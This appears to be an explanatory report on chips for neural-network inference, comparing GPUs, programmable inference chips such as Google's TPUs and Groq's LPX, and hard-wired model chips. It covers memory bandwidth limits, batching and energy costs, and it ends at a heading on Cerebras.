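# Application-specific chips for neural network inference: what is gained and lost by narrowing the workload

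## What inference is and which chips run it

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. During training, software runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. Inference is running new inputs through the trained network, with the weights fixed. A chatbot uses inference to write every reply, and a captioning program uses it to describe a photograph.

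Engineers can run inference on a general-purpose processor, on a chip designed only for inference, or on a chip whose wiring holds the weights of one model. Each is less flexible than the one before it, but runs faster and uses less energy. How good this trade-off is depends on the work, which is simple and extremely repetitive.

A layer of the network receives a list of numbers. To produce one output number, it multiplies each number on the list by a weight and adds up the products. It repeats this with a different set of weights for each output number. The whole operation is a matrix multiplication, and Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a deep learning model as effectively a long series of them in *All About Rooflines* (2025), part of *How To Scale Your Model*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, is a useful example because several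 chip makers publish speeds for it. It has 32 layers, each containing three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, according to *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec. Those matrices alone hold 5.6 billion weights. For each piece of text the model processes, nearly every weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 16 billion operations.

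### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model has to generate tokens one at a time because it needs each one before it can start on the next.

The whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process all its tokens together. It does this in the prefill phase, which also produces the first token of the answer. In the decode phase, the model produces the remaining tokens one after another. In each layer, the attention mechanism combines the newest token with information about all the earlier ones. Recomputing that information at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores it in the KV cache as sets of numbers called keys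 and values. Prefill builds the cache, and each decode step reads all of it and adds an entry.

In *From LLM to Silicon*, Ganti and Xu (2026) calculate the size of the key-value cache for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 parallel attention units, called heads, and every four heads share one set of keys and one set of values. For each token, a layer therefore stores 8 sets of keys and 8 sets of values, with 128 numbers per set and 2 bytes per number. Across all layers, this comes to 128 KB per token, or 256 MB for a conversation of 2,048 tokens. At around 120,000 tokens, close to the longest text the model accepts, the cache is as large as the weights.

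Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe prefill as often limited by calculation and decode as limited by memory. The reason is that current datacentre processors keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The processor also has faster memory on the chip itself, SRAM, but on a GPU this holds far less than a whole language model, so the weights pass through it a few at a time. By the time the processor has finished the last layer, the first layer's weights have been overwritten, and it must fetch them again for the next token. In prefill, one pass over the weights processes every token of the prompt, whereas in decode for a single user, a pass over 8 billion weights produces one token.

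A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. In DeepSeek V3, about 37 billion of roughly 700 billion weights are active for any one token, according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026). For a single user, decode has to read only the active weights for each token.

Decode takes most of the time in many applications. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek assigns about ten times as many machines to decode as to prefill in its own deployment of V3.

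### Chips from flexible to fixed

The central processing unit (CPU) is at the flexible end. It has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to run any program, including one full of branches and exceptions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on many numbers at once. Drawing pixels and multiplying matrices both need this kind of parallelism. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) recounts, NVIDIA opened its graphics processors to other uses by making them programmable and building a software system, CUDA, around them. GPUs are less general than CPUs, and recent ones contain blocks that only multiply matrices. But GPUs can still train and run almost any neural network, so engineers loosely count them as general-purpose.

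A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of small logic blocks with switchable connections. An engineer loads a configuration that makes the chip behave like a circuit made for the task, and can later replace it with another. The switches take up area and slow the signals, so a circuit on an FPGA is larger and slower than the same circuit made directly in silicon.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip designed for one task or a narrow class of tasks, whose circuit can't be changed after manufacture. The term covers very different chips. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is an ASIC for neural network training and inference, and it loads its weights from memory, so it can switch between models. The HC1 chip from the Canadian startup Taalas is an ASIC that holds the weights of Llama 3.1 8B in its circuit and runs only that model. (In August 2026 AMD (2026),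 NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, announced an agreement to acquire Taalas.) This report uses separate names for the two kinds. A programmable inference chip is an ASIC designed for inference that can load and run many different models. A hard-wired model chip is an ASIC whose circuits or wiring permanently hold one model's weights.

Building a function into silicon costs money before the first chip exists. Factories print chips layer by layer using photomasks, stencils that each carry the pattern of one layer, and a complete set of masks fits only one design. Design, testing and masks make up the non-recurring engineering cost (NRE), which is the same whether the company makes a hundred chips or a million. If engineers find a mistake after tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, the company usually has to pay for new masks.

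Taalas spent a total of $30 million on its first product, according to co-founder Ljubisa Bajic in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's launch statement of February 2026. That would come to $3,000 per chip if spread over 10,000 chips, or $30 per chip over a million. GPU buyers share the cost of NVIDIA's engineering with every other customer, whatever model each of them runs, but only users of the same model can share the cost of hard-wiring it. Taalas reduces that cost by keeping most of the design constant and changing two of the chip's metal layers for each new model, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026).

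### The bandwidth ceiling

Since decode reads the active weights once per token, a simple limit holds for a single user when the weights sit in memory outside the processor:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

Bandwidth here is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second. The formula does not include arithmetic speed.

Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second for its H200 GPU. Dividing 4,800 by 16 gives a ceiling of 300 tokens per second. *AI inference cast in silicon*, from heise online, reports a speed of about 230 and attributes the figure to NVIDIA's own baseline data. If that measurement also used 16-bit weights, the chip reached about three quarters of its ceiling. The KV cache explains little of the gap. Taalas assumes about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of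 output in its comparison chart, which cites an NVIDIA baseline for the H200. At those lengths the cache averages about 0.2 GB, compared with 16 GB for the weights.

The arithmetic takes far less time than fetching the weights. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, but this figure assumes a pattern of zeros in the weights that lets the chip skip half the work. Without that pattern, the peak is about 989 trillion. At that rate, the 16 billion operations for one token take 16 microseconds, while fetching the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy about half a percent of the time. Engineers call such a task memory-bound because its speed is limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

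The maximum generation speed rises in proportion to memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's B200, at 8 TB per second, could reach about 500 tokens per second on the same model. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, so the chip reads less data for each token. At 8 bits the H200's maximum doubles to 600 tokens per second, and at 4 bits it doubles again, though rounding the weights so coarsely can make the model's output worse.

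Larger models need several chips, and their real speed can be much further below the ceiling. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) considers a server with eight B200s and a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second. GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model, reads about 21 GB of active weights per token at 4 bits, so the ceiling is 3,047 tokens per second, but GPUs run far below that in practice. At 8 bits the ceiling is half as high, about 1,500, and the fastest result the paper reports, from software written specially for single-user speed, is 494. The paper attributes the shortfall to fixed delays, which more bandwidth does not shorten. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs and loses time starting and synchronising each one.

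### Batching

An operator with many users can get far more throughput from the same chip by batching, which means running one decode step for several requests together. The processor fetches each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and is used in 2 operations per request, so with a batch of *B* requests the processor does about *B* operations per byte of weights fetched.

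The chip has its own ratio, which is peak operations per second divided by memory bandwidth. For the H200 this is 989 trillion over 4.8 trillion, or 206 operations per byte. Modal's *What is memory bandwidth?* gives 295 for the older H100 and 281 for the B200. Multiplications by weights therefore stop being memory-bound at a batch of roughly 200 to 300 requests. Quantisation hardly changes this threshold if the arithmetic also uses the shorter format. At 8 bits the B200 can do twice as many operations per byte, 562, but each byte also holds twice as many weights, so the threshold is still 281. Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches because different requests use different experts. A big batch reads nearly all the weights, while each request uses only a few of them. For DeepSeek V3, which has about 19 times as many total weights as active ones, the threshold on a B200 rises to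 more than 5,000 requests.

These estimates leave out the KV cache, which is private to each request, so batching does nothing to spread the cost of reading it. Davies and colleagues put both terms in their formula: the memory time for a decode step is the weights plus all the caches in the batch, divided by the bandwidth. Applied to Llama 3.1 8B on an H200, with 16-bit numbers and 2,048 tokens of text per request, it gives these upper limits:

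| Requests in the batch | GB read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 294 | 294 |
| 32 | 25 | 195 | 6,200 |
| 206 | 71 | 67 | 13,900 |

Batching multiplies the chip's output by more than forty but cuts each user's speed to less than a quarter. Even at 206 requests, reading from memory takes about 15 milliseconds and the arithmetic a little over 3, so decode as a whole is still memory-bound. On this chip and model, once each request carries more than about 600 tokens, reading its cache takes longer than doing its arithmetic, so no batch size will make the arithmetic take as long as the reading. Davies and colleagues find much the same for bigger models. At a batch of 32, with long texts, Llama 3 405B does about 42 operations per byte and DeepSeek V3 about 90.

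Measurements show the same trade-off between total output and speed for each user. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, recorded a total of 5,994 tokens per second from a B200 running Llama 3.3 70B when each user received 45 tokens per second, and 2,352 when each received 108. An operator who wants cheap tokens picks the slower setting, while one whose customers pay for quick replies gets much less output from the same hardware.

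Arithmetic speed has been growing faster than memory bandwidth for a long time. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that every mainstream GPU now has far too much arithmetic capacity for decode and too little memory.

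### Three positions

Chip makers and their customers disagree about how to handle this mismatch. The case for GPUs, as Shan and colleagues put it, is that software can move them between prefill, cheap decode and fast decode as demand changes, whereas buyers of specialised chips fix the mix when they order. Patrick, Smolcic and colleagues, drawing on their experience of running the chip company Groq's public cloud, argue for programmable inference chips. Spreading the weights across the SRAM of many such chips, they say, removes the HBM bottleneck and still lets the operator load another model. Bajic argues for hard-wired model chips because weights built into the circuit need no fetching, and calls for "the production of optimal silicon for each individual model".

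## Where a narrower chip saves energy and time

A chip's power consumption is the energy it uses per operation multiplied by the number of operations it performs per second. Cooling limits how much power a chip can draw, so at that limit engineers can make it faster only by reducing the energy per operation. Most of the savings from a narrower design therefore both reduce energy use and increase speed.

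### What arithmetic and memory cost

Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published a widely used list of these energy figures in *Computing's Energy Problem* (2014). The figures are for chips made with a 45-nanometre process, several generations behind today's. NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reproduces the list in the slides of a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). Energies are in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. DRAM is the dense memory used in both HBM stacks and ordinary computer memory.

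| Operation (45 nm) | Energy, pJ |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small (8 KB) on-chip memory | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM | 640 |

Multiplying an input by a 16-bit weight and adding the product to a running sum takes 1.5 pJ. Fetching the weight from DRAM takes 320 pJ, half the 640 pJ needed for a 32-bit read and more than 200 times the energy of the arithmetic. Distance also increases the energy of reads within the chip. Dally puts a 32-bit read at 5 pJ from a memory of a few kilobytes next to the arithmetic units, and at 50 pJ from one of several megabytes elsewhere on the chip.

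Newer chips use less energy for all of this, but the proportions are similar. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit floating-point operation, 0.6 pJ for sending one bit across a chip and 5 pJ for reading one bit from DRAM. At those rates, a multiplication and an addition together use 0.3 pJ, while fetching the 16-bit weight from DRAM uses 80 pJ, about 270 times as much. For HBM4, the generation introduced in 2026, Ma and Patterson give a rough figure of 40 watts per stack at 1,638 GB per second. That is 3 pJ per bit, or 49 pJ per weight, still about 160 times the energy used for the arithmetic.

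### The cost of instructions

For each calculation, a CPU fetches an instruction, decodes it, reads the numbers from registers (small, fast stores beside the arithmetic circuits), does the arithmetic and writes the result back. John Hennessy of Stanford, in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026), puts the control work at 20 to 40 picojoules (pJ) per instruction on Horowitz's scale, for a CPU that handles several instructions at once. Each access to the registers adds about 6 pJ, while an 8-bit addition itself uses 0.03 pJ. Dally's slides give an example with a larger gap, an ARM processor core that uses 250 pJ on an instruction whose 16-bit addition needs 0.032 pJ.

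On a chip designed for one calculation, the circuit layout fixes the order of operations, so the chip doesn't need a separate instruction for each. But removing instructions is only a small part of what specialisation can save, as Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues show in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (2011). They turned an ordinary four-core processor design, step by step, into a chip for compressing high-definition video into the H.264 format. The original processor used about 500 times as much energy for this task as an existing single-purpose chip.

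The team measured an average of 140 pJ per instruction and about 8.6 billion instructions per frame of video. Eliminating instruction fetching and decoding would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Removing everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it 20-fold, far short of 500-fold. The rest had to come from better arithmetic circuits, matched to the 8- to 16-bit numbers in video and to the pattern of the calculation.

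The team first made changes that also suit many other programs. They let a single instruction act on 8 to 18 numbers at once, let each core issue two or three operations per cycle, and merged common sequences of operations into single instructions. GPUs and modern CPUs have similar features. These changes made the chip 14 times as fast and cut its energy use to a tenth, but it still used 50 times as much energy as the single-purpose chip. About 90% of its energy still went to overhead, because the operations used so little.

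Then the team built separate hardware for each stage of the encoding. One stage searches the previous frame for the best match to a block of pixels, using a grid of 256 small units that compares 256 pairs of pixels in one cycle. The registers feeding the grid can shift a whole block by one pixel in any direction, so each pixel can be used in many comparisons without being reloaded from memory. Instructions that trigger this much work reduced total energy to 1/160 of the starting level, within a factor of three of the single-purpose chip.

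The last stage of H.264 encoding processes data serially, with many branches, and even custom hardware cut its energy use only 8-fold, compared with 60- to 350-fold for the stages with regular, parallel arithmetic. The matrix multiplications in a neural network are among the most regular and parallel kinds of arithmetic.

### Reusing data and placing memory

Google's first TPU, described in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), applied the same approach to neural networks. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells that each multiply and add. The chip first loads one weight into each cell. Inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right per clock cycle. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum to the cell below. Finished sums come out at the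 bottom.

After one read from memory, an input takes part in 256 multiplications as it crosses the array, and the unfinished sums never go back to memory. Each wire only has to reach the neighbouring cell. In a later talk, *Architectures for the AI Era*, Jouppi (2025) estimates that such an array reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than 10-fold. The array also needs very few instructions, because one 12-byte instruction multiplies a whole batch of inputs by the loaded weights. For a batch of 200, that is about 13 million multiply-adds.

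The TPU's memory is also simpler. A CPU runs programs whose next read can't be predicted with certainty, so it keeps recently used data in caches and uses energy checking them for each request. The order of reads in a neural network is known before the program runs, so software can place the data in advance, and the TPU has no caches. Instead, it has a 24 MB buffer for intermediate results, a separate queue for weights and 4 MB for the sums from the array.

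Jouppi and colleagues report that, to keep the array busy, the chip had to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times before fetching another. To size the memory for sums, the engineers rounded this up to 2,048 sets, then doubled it so that the array could fill one half while the chip emptied the other. The 24 MB buffer turned out to be larger than the software needed. After engineers improved how the software allocated space, the most demanding of six applications fitted in 14 MB.

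Leaving out functions also frees up area. The first TPU doesn't predict branches, reorder instructions or switch between programs, and control circuits take up 2% of its surface. Hennessy gives the same figure for the second TPU. For a core of Intel's Skylake CPU, he gives 30% for control, 33% for caches and only 21% for arithmetic. With the space it saved, the first TPU held 25 times as many multiply-add units as NVIDIA's K80 GPU of the time, on a chip at most half the size of Intel's Haswell CPU.

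A simpler chip can still waste power when it is lightly loaded. The first TPU drew 28 watts when idle and 40 when busy, while the K80 drew 25 when idle and 98 when busy. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the TPU's high idle power to its 15-month development schedule, which left no time to add many energy-saving features.

### Smaller numbers

The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, because the circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. In Horowitz's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 pJ and an 8-bit one uses 0.2 pJ, about 15 times less. Floating-point numbers, which have an exponent to cover a wider range, take more energy than integers. According to Jouppi and colleagues, 8-bit integers use 6 times less energy than 16-bit floating-point numbers for multiplication and 13 times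 less for addition. The circuits are also 6 times smaller for multiplication and 38 times smaller for addition.

Shorter weights also take proportionally less energy to fetch, which matters more when memory access uses most of the energy. Training needs more precision than inference, but the first TPU could omit most of that precision because Google bought GPUs for training. It ran at full speed only when both weights and inputs were 8-bit integers, and at a quarter of that speed when both were 16-bit.

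GPU designers have since adopted short formats too. In a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally says that NVIDIA's GPUs became 5,000 times faster over 12 years, and he attributes a 32-fold gain to short formats and only a 3-fold gain to better manufacturing. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs work directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers, so a chip that supports only 4-bit arithmetic no longer has a large advantage over GPUs from the format alone.

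A specialised chip can still gain from formats that GPUs don't support. *TENET* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an accelerator for models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Multiplying an input by one of these weights negates it, sets it to zero or leaves it unchanged, so the chip needs no multipliers for those layers. A weight with three possible values requires log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, and the design stores each one in 1.6 bits. Existing hardware typically stores such weights in 2 bits and converts them to a longer format before multiplying.

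Huang and colleagues report that the ASIC version is 21 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's A100 GPU and 2.7 times as fast on average. The comparison favours the new design because the A100 is several generations old and lacks the short number formats of newer GPUs. The gain also depends on developers training models for these restricted weights, and the attention calculations still need longer numbers.

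### The first TPU against its rivals

Google had considered special chips for its datacentres since 2006, but for years the few applications that could use them ran on spare CPU capacity at almost no cost. In 2013, however, a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks for speech recognition would require Google to double its datacentre capacity. The company aimed for 10 times the cost-performance of GPUs and had the TPU in its datacentres by 2015.

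Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with a Haswell CPU and the K80 GPU, all in use at Google in the same period. They ran six production applications that represented 95% of the company's neural network inference. The applications predate the era of large language models, and each had between 5 million and 100 million weights. Weighted by actual use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. A TPU server delivered 14 to 16 times as much performance per watt as a GPU server. Excluding the power used by the host CPUs, the advantage was 25 to 29 times.

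The TPU was 71 times as fast as the CPU on one image network, but only 1.2 times as fast on one of the two language-type networks, where it was no better than the GPU. Four of the six applications were limited by memory bandwidth on the TPU, whose external memory delivered 34 GB per second, compared with 160 GB per second for each K80 chip. Averaged over the applications, the array spent 43% of its cycles waiting for weights.

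The team then modelled design changes. Raising the clock speed alone barely improved performance, and a larger array made average performance slightly worse. Giving the TPU the same type of memory as the K80 made it 3.2 times as fast, after allowing for communication with the host. The faster memory would have raised the power budget of a four-chip server from 861 to about 900 watts. So even in 2015, Google's designers had made arithmetic so efficient that memory limited the chip's performance.

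Part of the TPU's lead came from its predictable timing. One application had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. The GPU could meet this limit only with batches of 16, which left it at 37% of its maximum throughput. The TPU could use batches of 200 and ran at 80% of its maximum. Its delays varied little because it had no caches that might miss and no other programs to switch to, so operators could load it more heavily without breaking the limit.

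The K80 was easy to beat, however, because NVIDIA had designed that generation for graphics and scientific computing. It did deep learning in 32-bit floating point, with one multiplication and addition per instruction. The 15-fold gap therefore comes from shorter numbers and fewer instructions as well as a narrower design, and GPU makers could close much of it while keeping their chips programmable.

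### The GPU designers' reply

GPU designers reduced the energy overhead per operation by making each instruction do more arithmetic. Dally estimates that, for a 45-nanometre process, a GPU uses about 30 pJ to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs, whether the instruction starts one multiplication or many. In 2017, NVIDIA's Volta generation introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. NVIDIA calls the circuits that carry it out tensor cores.

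Dally's slides give an overhead percentage for each of four successive instructions. The 2,000% and 500% are the overhead divided by the arithmetic energy, while the 22% and 16% are closer to the overhead divided by the total energy. The fourth column below shows all four recalculated as a share of the total.

| GPU instruction | Arithmetic, pJ | Dally's overhead | Share of total energy | Maximum gain from removing it |
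|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add, 16-bit | 1.5 | 2,000% | 95% | 21× |
| Four multiply-adds | 6 | 500% | 83% | 6× |
| Matrix multiply, 16-bit | 110 | 22% | 21% | 1.27× |
| Matrix multiply, 8-bit integer | 160 | 16% | 16% | 1.19× |

The last column follows from a simple formula. If overhead makes up a share *f* of the energy, removing all of it leaves 1 − *f*, so the efficiency improves by at most

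**1 ÷ (1 − *f*)**

If overhead accounts for 20% of a chip's energy use, removing all of it improves energy efficiency by only 1.25 times. A 10-fold gain requires removing 90% of the energy. In the 2026 lecture, Dally put the overhead of the GPUs NVIDIA now ships at about 11%, so removing it would improve efficiency by at most 1.12 times.

Hameed and colleagues noted in 2011 that floating-point operations use about 10 times as much energy as the small integer operations in video, so a processor that performs 10 floating-point operations at once is already close to the best efficiency it can reach on such work. The 500-fold gap in their experiment depended on arithmetic that used very little energy and on an ordinary CPU as the starting point, so it is weak evidence of how far a GPU with matrix instructions is from the ideal.

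Dally's percentages hold only for full matrices. In decode for a single user, the model multiplies a matrix of weights by a single column of inputs, so only one column in four is used in a 4-by-4 multiplication. The overhead per useful operation is then four times as large, and the chip may also spend energy on the empty columns. His figures also come from one company's estimates of its own products.

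Dally's slides also list 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt for a test chip that NVIDIA built for inference, and 9 trillion for the H100 GPU. That gap overstates what a narrower chip would save. The test chip used 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and ran at a very low voltage, while the H100's figure is for 8-bit numbers. The test chip also had an area of only 0.153 square millimetres, whereas the H100 has to power its HBM and its links to other chips. Dally describes such accelerators as testbeds for future GPU cores, so NVIDIA can add whatever works to a programmable chip.

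### What remains is mostly data movement

Instruction overhead and arithmetic each account for little of the energy used in decode. The estimates below of the energy per token for Llama 3.1 8B use the newer figures of 3 pJ per bit read from HBM4 and 0.15 pJ per operation, and assume 16-bit weights and 2,048 tokens of text per request.

| Phase and batch | Reading weights, mJ per token | Reading KV cache, mJ per token | Arithmetic, mJ per token | Maximum gain if memory reads were free |
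|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 request | 390 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 166× |
| Decode, 32 requests | 12 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 9× |
| Decode, 206 requests | 1.9 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 4.5× |
| Prefill, one 2,048-token prompt | 0.2 | close to 0 | 2.4 | 1.1× |

For a single user, more than 99% of this energy goes on reading memory. Even if half-empty matrices and instruction overhead made the arithmetic use five times as much energy, it would take 12 millijoules (mJ), compared with almost 400 mJ for reading memory. Batching narrows this gap, but reading the KV cache alone still takes more energy than the arithmetic. In prefill, however, arithmetic takes most of the energy, so a more efficient chip has to save on arithmetic, where GPUs have already made most of the available gains.

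The estimates leave out the energy that a real chip unavoidably loses to leakage in circuits waiting for data and uses to move data across the chip, so the theoretical maximum of 166 times is unreachable. At 0.6 pJ per bit, carrying 8 billion 16-bit weights across the width of a chip takes 77 mJ per token. Moving the weights from HBM into on-chip memory would therefore save a lot of energy for a single user, but saving most of the energy would also require putting each weight close to the circuit that multiplies by it.

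Researchers had reached the same conclusion about other software well before language models. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) finds that for most CPU applications the memory system uses more energy than the processor. By the formula above, even a processor that used no energy would then cut the total by less than half. The paper concludes that large gains require algorithms that leave DRAM mostly idle. Hameed and colleagues warned that when memory uses most of the energy, an ASIC and a processor will use similar amounts unless engineers also restructure the algorithm or the memory.

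In *Efficient Kernel Mapping and Comprehensive System Evaluation of LLM Acceleration on a CGLA*, Ando, Eto and colleagues (2025) ran the Qwen3 language models on a reconfigurable accelerator, with an ordinary CPU handling the KV cache and other parts of the program. They projected that a 28-nanometre ASIC version would use up to 44 times less energy per task than NVIDIA's RTX 4090 but respond more slowly. During decode, their prototype spent most of its time transferring data between the CPU's memory and the accelerator, so faster arithmetic would have helped very little.

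Ma and Patterson therefore look for ways to give decode hardware more memory capacity and bandwidth and shorter delays between chips, and deliberately leave arithmetic speed aside. They also point out that no GPU or TPU so far has been designed solely for language-model inference. Inference versions have usually been scaled-down training systems.

Ma and Patterson propose, among other options, putting arithmetic circuits into the bottom layer of an HBM stack. The bandwidth stays the same, but the data travels a shorter distance, which they estimate reduces power 2- to 3-fold. Putting processors inside the memory chips themselves could deliver 5 to 10 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory. But software would then have to divide the model into pieces of only 32 to 64 MB that rarely exchange data, and processors made in a memory factory are slower and use more power. They therefore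 prefer separate processor and memory chips placed very close together, with 2 to 5 times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory.

GPUs can use some of these improvements too, and they already use HBM, which by Ma and Patterson's rough figures needs about a tenth as much energy per bit as an ordinary DDR5 memory module. A narrower chip has the larger advantage when its designers know enough about the model to keep the weights on the chip, near the arithmetic units, and avoid most reads from external memory.

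## The case for chips built for inference that can run any model

Supporters of programmable inference chips argue that the calculations inside language models change slowly, even though developers keep releasing new models. Almost all current language models are transformers. In each layer, a feed-forward part takes the output of attention and passes it through a few large matrices (three per layer in Llama 3.1 8B). In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert is a separate set of feed-forward matrices.

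Etched, an American startup that designs inference chips, argued in 2024 that model architectures had converged. It said that OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's Llama 3 (2024) were nearly identical apart from their scale. Its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, told the podcast Masters of Scale that he had come to expect a "plateau of AI architectures", and compared this to the history of CPU instruction sets, which once came in many kinds.

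On this view, an individual model is a poor basis for a chip because models change faster than hardware can. Amin Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google has to predict years ahead what its customers will need when a chip reaches the market. OpenAI began designing its first inference chip, Jalapeño, in mid-2024, before the release of any of the three models on which the company later published results.

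Many transformer developers have since moved to mixtures of experts, and DeepSeek's models compress the keys and values before storing them. Both changes affect how much memory and arithmetic a model needs, but most of the work is still matrix multiplication, so a programmable chip can run these models with new software.

### Systolic arrays and Google's TPU 8i

Like the first TPU, Google's current ones multiply matrices with systolic arrays. These arrays work best in prefill and with large batches, when many inputs pass through each set of weights. A 256-by-256 array that loads one row of weights per clock cycle takes 256 cycles to load, and a single user's token then uses each weight only once. Arrays also waste capacity when a matrix's dimensions aren't multiples of their own. A matrix 300 columns wide fills a 256-column array on the first pass but uses only 44 columns on the second. *OpenAI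 Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) notes that the large arrays in TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Etched's chips can require large batches or matrices whose dimensions divide evenly by the array's.

In April 2026, Google announced separate chips for training and inference for the first time. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has 20% less peak arithmetic throughput than the training chip, TPU 8t, but 32% more memory bandwidth (Gupta and Mugazambi 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The 8i can do about 1,170 operations at 4-bit precision for each byte it reads from HBM, compared with 1,930 for the 8t, so it is better balanced for decode.

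The previous TPU had four specialised units for looking up entries in the huge tables that recommendation systems use. The 8t keeps such units, but in the 8i Google replaced them with a single engine for collectives, the steps in which many cores combine their partial results. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, this engine cuts the on-chip delay of these steps to a fifth.

The 8t and 8i also connect their chips differently. The 8t uses a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message may have to travel half of each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. A mixture-of-experts model often sends tokens to experts on distant chips, so this delay recurs in every layer. The 8i connects chips in small groups and links the groups directly, which reduces the maximum to seven hops.

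The 8i has 384 MB of SRAM, three times as much as the previous generation. Vahdat says Google chose this amount to fit the KV caches of reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. One chip's SRAM would hold only about 3,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's cache. But the 1,024 active chips of a full system have 393 GB in total, so a long cache can stay in SRAM if the operator spreads it across enough chips.

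Google reports that its inference chip delivers up to 80% better inference performance per dollar than the previous TPU and up to twice the performance per watt. The training chip also doubles performance per watt, so much of the energy gain probably comes from newer hardware rather than from separating inference from training. Both chips can run training and inference, and existing programs run on either.

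### Groq's compiler-scheduled chips

Groq, a startup founded by the former Google engineer Jonathan Ross, removed HBM and kept all of a model's weights in SRAM. NVIDIA obtained the technology in December 2025 and sells the current chip, the LP30, in a rack of 256 called Groq 3 LPX. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) traces the design to a processor that Groq described in 2020.

As NVIDIA explains, the chip has separate units for multiplying matrices, doing simpler arithmetic, rearranging data and storing it, all of which work on blocks of 320 bytes. Each operation takes a known number of clock cycles, so the compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions, can schedule which block each unit will handle in each cycle before the run begins. The chip therefore has no caches, branch prediction or circuits for reordering instructions. The clocks of separate chips drift slightly,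 but the links between them correct for this, so hundreds of chips can run on one schedule.

The schedule is most useful when several chips share a calculation. In tensor parallelism, each chip multiplies by a part of every matrix, and the chips then combine their results. On an ordinary network, one chip requests a transfer, another confirms that the data is ready, and competing messages queue. With few users the messages are tiny, and these steps can take longer than sending the data. NVIDIA says that on LPX the compiler chooses in advance the clock cycle in which each block of data leaves and the route it takes. A chip can send the first finished block of a result while it is still calculating the rest.

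The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second on an NVIDIA system running Google's Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, with 100,000 tokens of input. The speed was almost the same with 10,000 tokens of input. The next-fastest public service reached about 870 tokens per second, but Tom's Hardware points out that the comparison is uneven because the NVIDIA system handled one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services had many customers.

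At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds. The rack's SRAM can deliver 40,000 TB per second, enough to read all 31 billion weights in less than 2 microseconds even at 16 bits each. Fetching weights therefore barely limits the speed, and most of the time must go to other things, such as passing results between chips and waiting for one layer to finish before the next can start.

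### Cerebras's wafer-sized processor

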